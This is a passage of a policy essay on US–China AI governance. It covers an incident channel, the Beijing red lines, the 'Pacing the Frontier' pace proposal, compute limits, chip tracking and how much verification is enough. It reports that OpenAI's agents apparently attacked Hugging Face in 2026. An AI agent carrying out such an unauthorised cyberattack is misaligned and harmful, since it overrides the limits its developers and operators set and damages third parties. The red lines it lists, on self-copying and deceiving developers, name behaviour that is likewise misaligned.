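The governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger a warning or what would happen after one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

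The attack on Hugging Face shows why companies' own monitoring matters. It began on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI says it did not learn until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, US officials might have had nothing to report for nine days, and Chinese officials could have mistakenly concluded that the attack was deliberate, though a channel between the two governments would still have let them ask about it.

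### Unofficial talks and the Beijing red lines

Scientists have agreed on more than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants signed a statement of red lines that no AI system should cross. Under the first, no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Others concern seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks and deceiving developers.

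The signatories also wanted governments to require registration of models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or ability. Officials could count registered models and training runs, but deciding whether an AI has crossed a red line takes judgement. The red line on cyberattacks, for example, applies only when an AI acts autonomously and causes serious financial loss or similar harm, so experts could disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack crossed it.

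Fu Ying of CnAISDA has taken part in unofficial talks for years. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in Beijing in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". But in Paris in February 2025 she said few people saw much promise in US–China cooperation on AI, and she blamed American efforts to block China's technology for "poisoning the atmosphere", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

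### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", supporting a jointly set pace of AI development. A joint pace would avoid the simplest form of the China argument, that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones carried on. It would still require a way to get China to agree and a way to check that it complies.

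In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

This order partly answers the objection about China. Outside evaluators need not delay a model much, so American companies can accept them without waiting for Beijing. Coordination between American companies could reduce their lead and might need government approval to avoid breaking competition law. Only the third step needs Chinese consent. Amodei also supports strict chip controls, which could give American developers more time to spend on safety, but Fu's complaint suggests that the same controls make Chinese officials less willing to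 cooperate.

### The objection in its best form

A joint limit could erase the United States' lead even if China obeyed it, which is a better objection than the usual one that China would cheat. Suppose an American developer reaches the agreed limit in January, a Chinese developer reaches it in July, and the limit stays in place until December. The two would be level by July. The United States could try to preserve its lead by negotiating a lower limit for China, but Beijing would have little reason to sign.

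The risk of cheating makes this worse. American developers face scrutiny from journalists and courts, and their employees may speak out, so a project would probably be harder to hide in the United States than in China. A country only a few months behind could also take the lead with a fairly short period of secret work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which affects its incentives. He thought September's modest results might be near the most that current relations allow.

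Supporters of a joint limit can reply that the United States would keep its larger stock of chips. If the agreement collapsed, American developers would have lost some of their lead in models, but they could start rebuilding it with more computing power than their rivals. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how dangerous the next models are likely to be and how much a few months' lead is worth.

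The White House has not accepted any such limit. In September Trump answered calls for regulation by insisting that "we are leading China, and all others", in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Yet the day after meeting Xi, he said the two of them would "do some joint guardrails", because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details. His administration seems willing to discuss accidents and misuse but has shown no interest in slowing American developers.

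Chinese officials have not offered to slow down either. Xi and Guo speak of human control, cooperation and the UN, all of which are compatible with building more capable models as quickly as possible. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may see a proposed slowdown as an attempt to protect an American lead.

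### Counting chips and training runs

A workable agreement needs to limit something that inspectors can count. Governments cannot count intelligence, but they can count chips and estimate the computing power used in a training run. Take a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law and the AI Diffusion Rule. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at most, and perhaps 400 trillion in practice. A training run at the limit would therefore need

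10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With 30,000 H100s, the run would take about 96 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 42 megawatts. Inspectors could look for a site of that size through electricity records, satellite images and chip purchases.

Smaller training runs are much harder to find. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would need only about 3 megawatts by the same estimate, and used 512 for R1's reinforcement learning. An ordinary commercial data centre could hold projects of this size, so inspectors looking for giant data centres would miss them. A developer might also split a large run between several sites, although slow links between them would make training less efficient.

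The limit would also have to fall over time. If the computing needed to train a model falls as quickly as Amodei's guess for training costs, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take a quarter as many next year and a sixteenth the year after, so a fixed limit would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent.

Open weights create a different problem, because an agreement might stop DeepSeek from training a larger model, but people around the world could go on improving the models it had already released. Each would need far less computing power than the original developer, and many would be outside both countries. But Fu argued in Paris that open models make safety flaws easier to find, and said the complete opacity of some companies' models worried her more. Foreign inspectors can use published weights to test what a developer can build, but they can't learn anything from them about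 a stronger model that the developer has kept secret.

### Chip tracking

Tracking chips could help inspectors find hidden clusters, and the Chip Security Act would require it for advanced American chips sent abroad. IFP proposes locating chips by timing their replies to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

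Timing can help confirm that a chip is in an approved country, but it cannot show what the chip is doing. It also misses chips that are switched off, were smuggled before tracking began or were made by Huawei. An agreement would need records from chip factories in both countries, and probably visits to data centres to check the records against the machines.

China might refuse tracking that Washington controls, given its earlier suspicions about the H20. Beijing would more easily accept a system that both governments could inspect or that a third party operated. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help monitor agreements, although each government would then have to trust that AI.

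### How much checking is enough

Perfect checks are unnecessary if cheating carries enough risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, an open race is worth 2, and gaining a secret lead is worth 5. If the rival catches a cheat with probability *d* and starts racing too, cheating is worth

5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*

This is less than 4 when *d* is more than one-third. For a secret project lasting six months, inspectors would need only about a 7% chance of finding it each month.

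If a secret lead would be worth 20, because the winner could dominate the world, *d* must exceed 89%, or about 31% a month. People who expect a decisive victory therefore have reason to demand much stricter checks than people who expect only a commercial advantage, even if the two groups agree about China's intentions.

The other side also needs to be able to respond before the cheater has gained too much. It could resume its own training or impose trade penalties, which the two countries have already used against each other. When Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, Beijing answered the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both then shelved their measures under a truce, CNA reported. Beijing could respond quickly because the American rule was public, but a response to a secret training run could not begin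 until someone discovered it.
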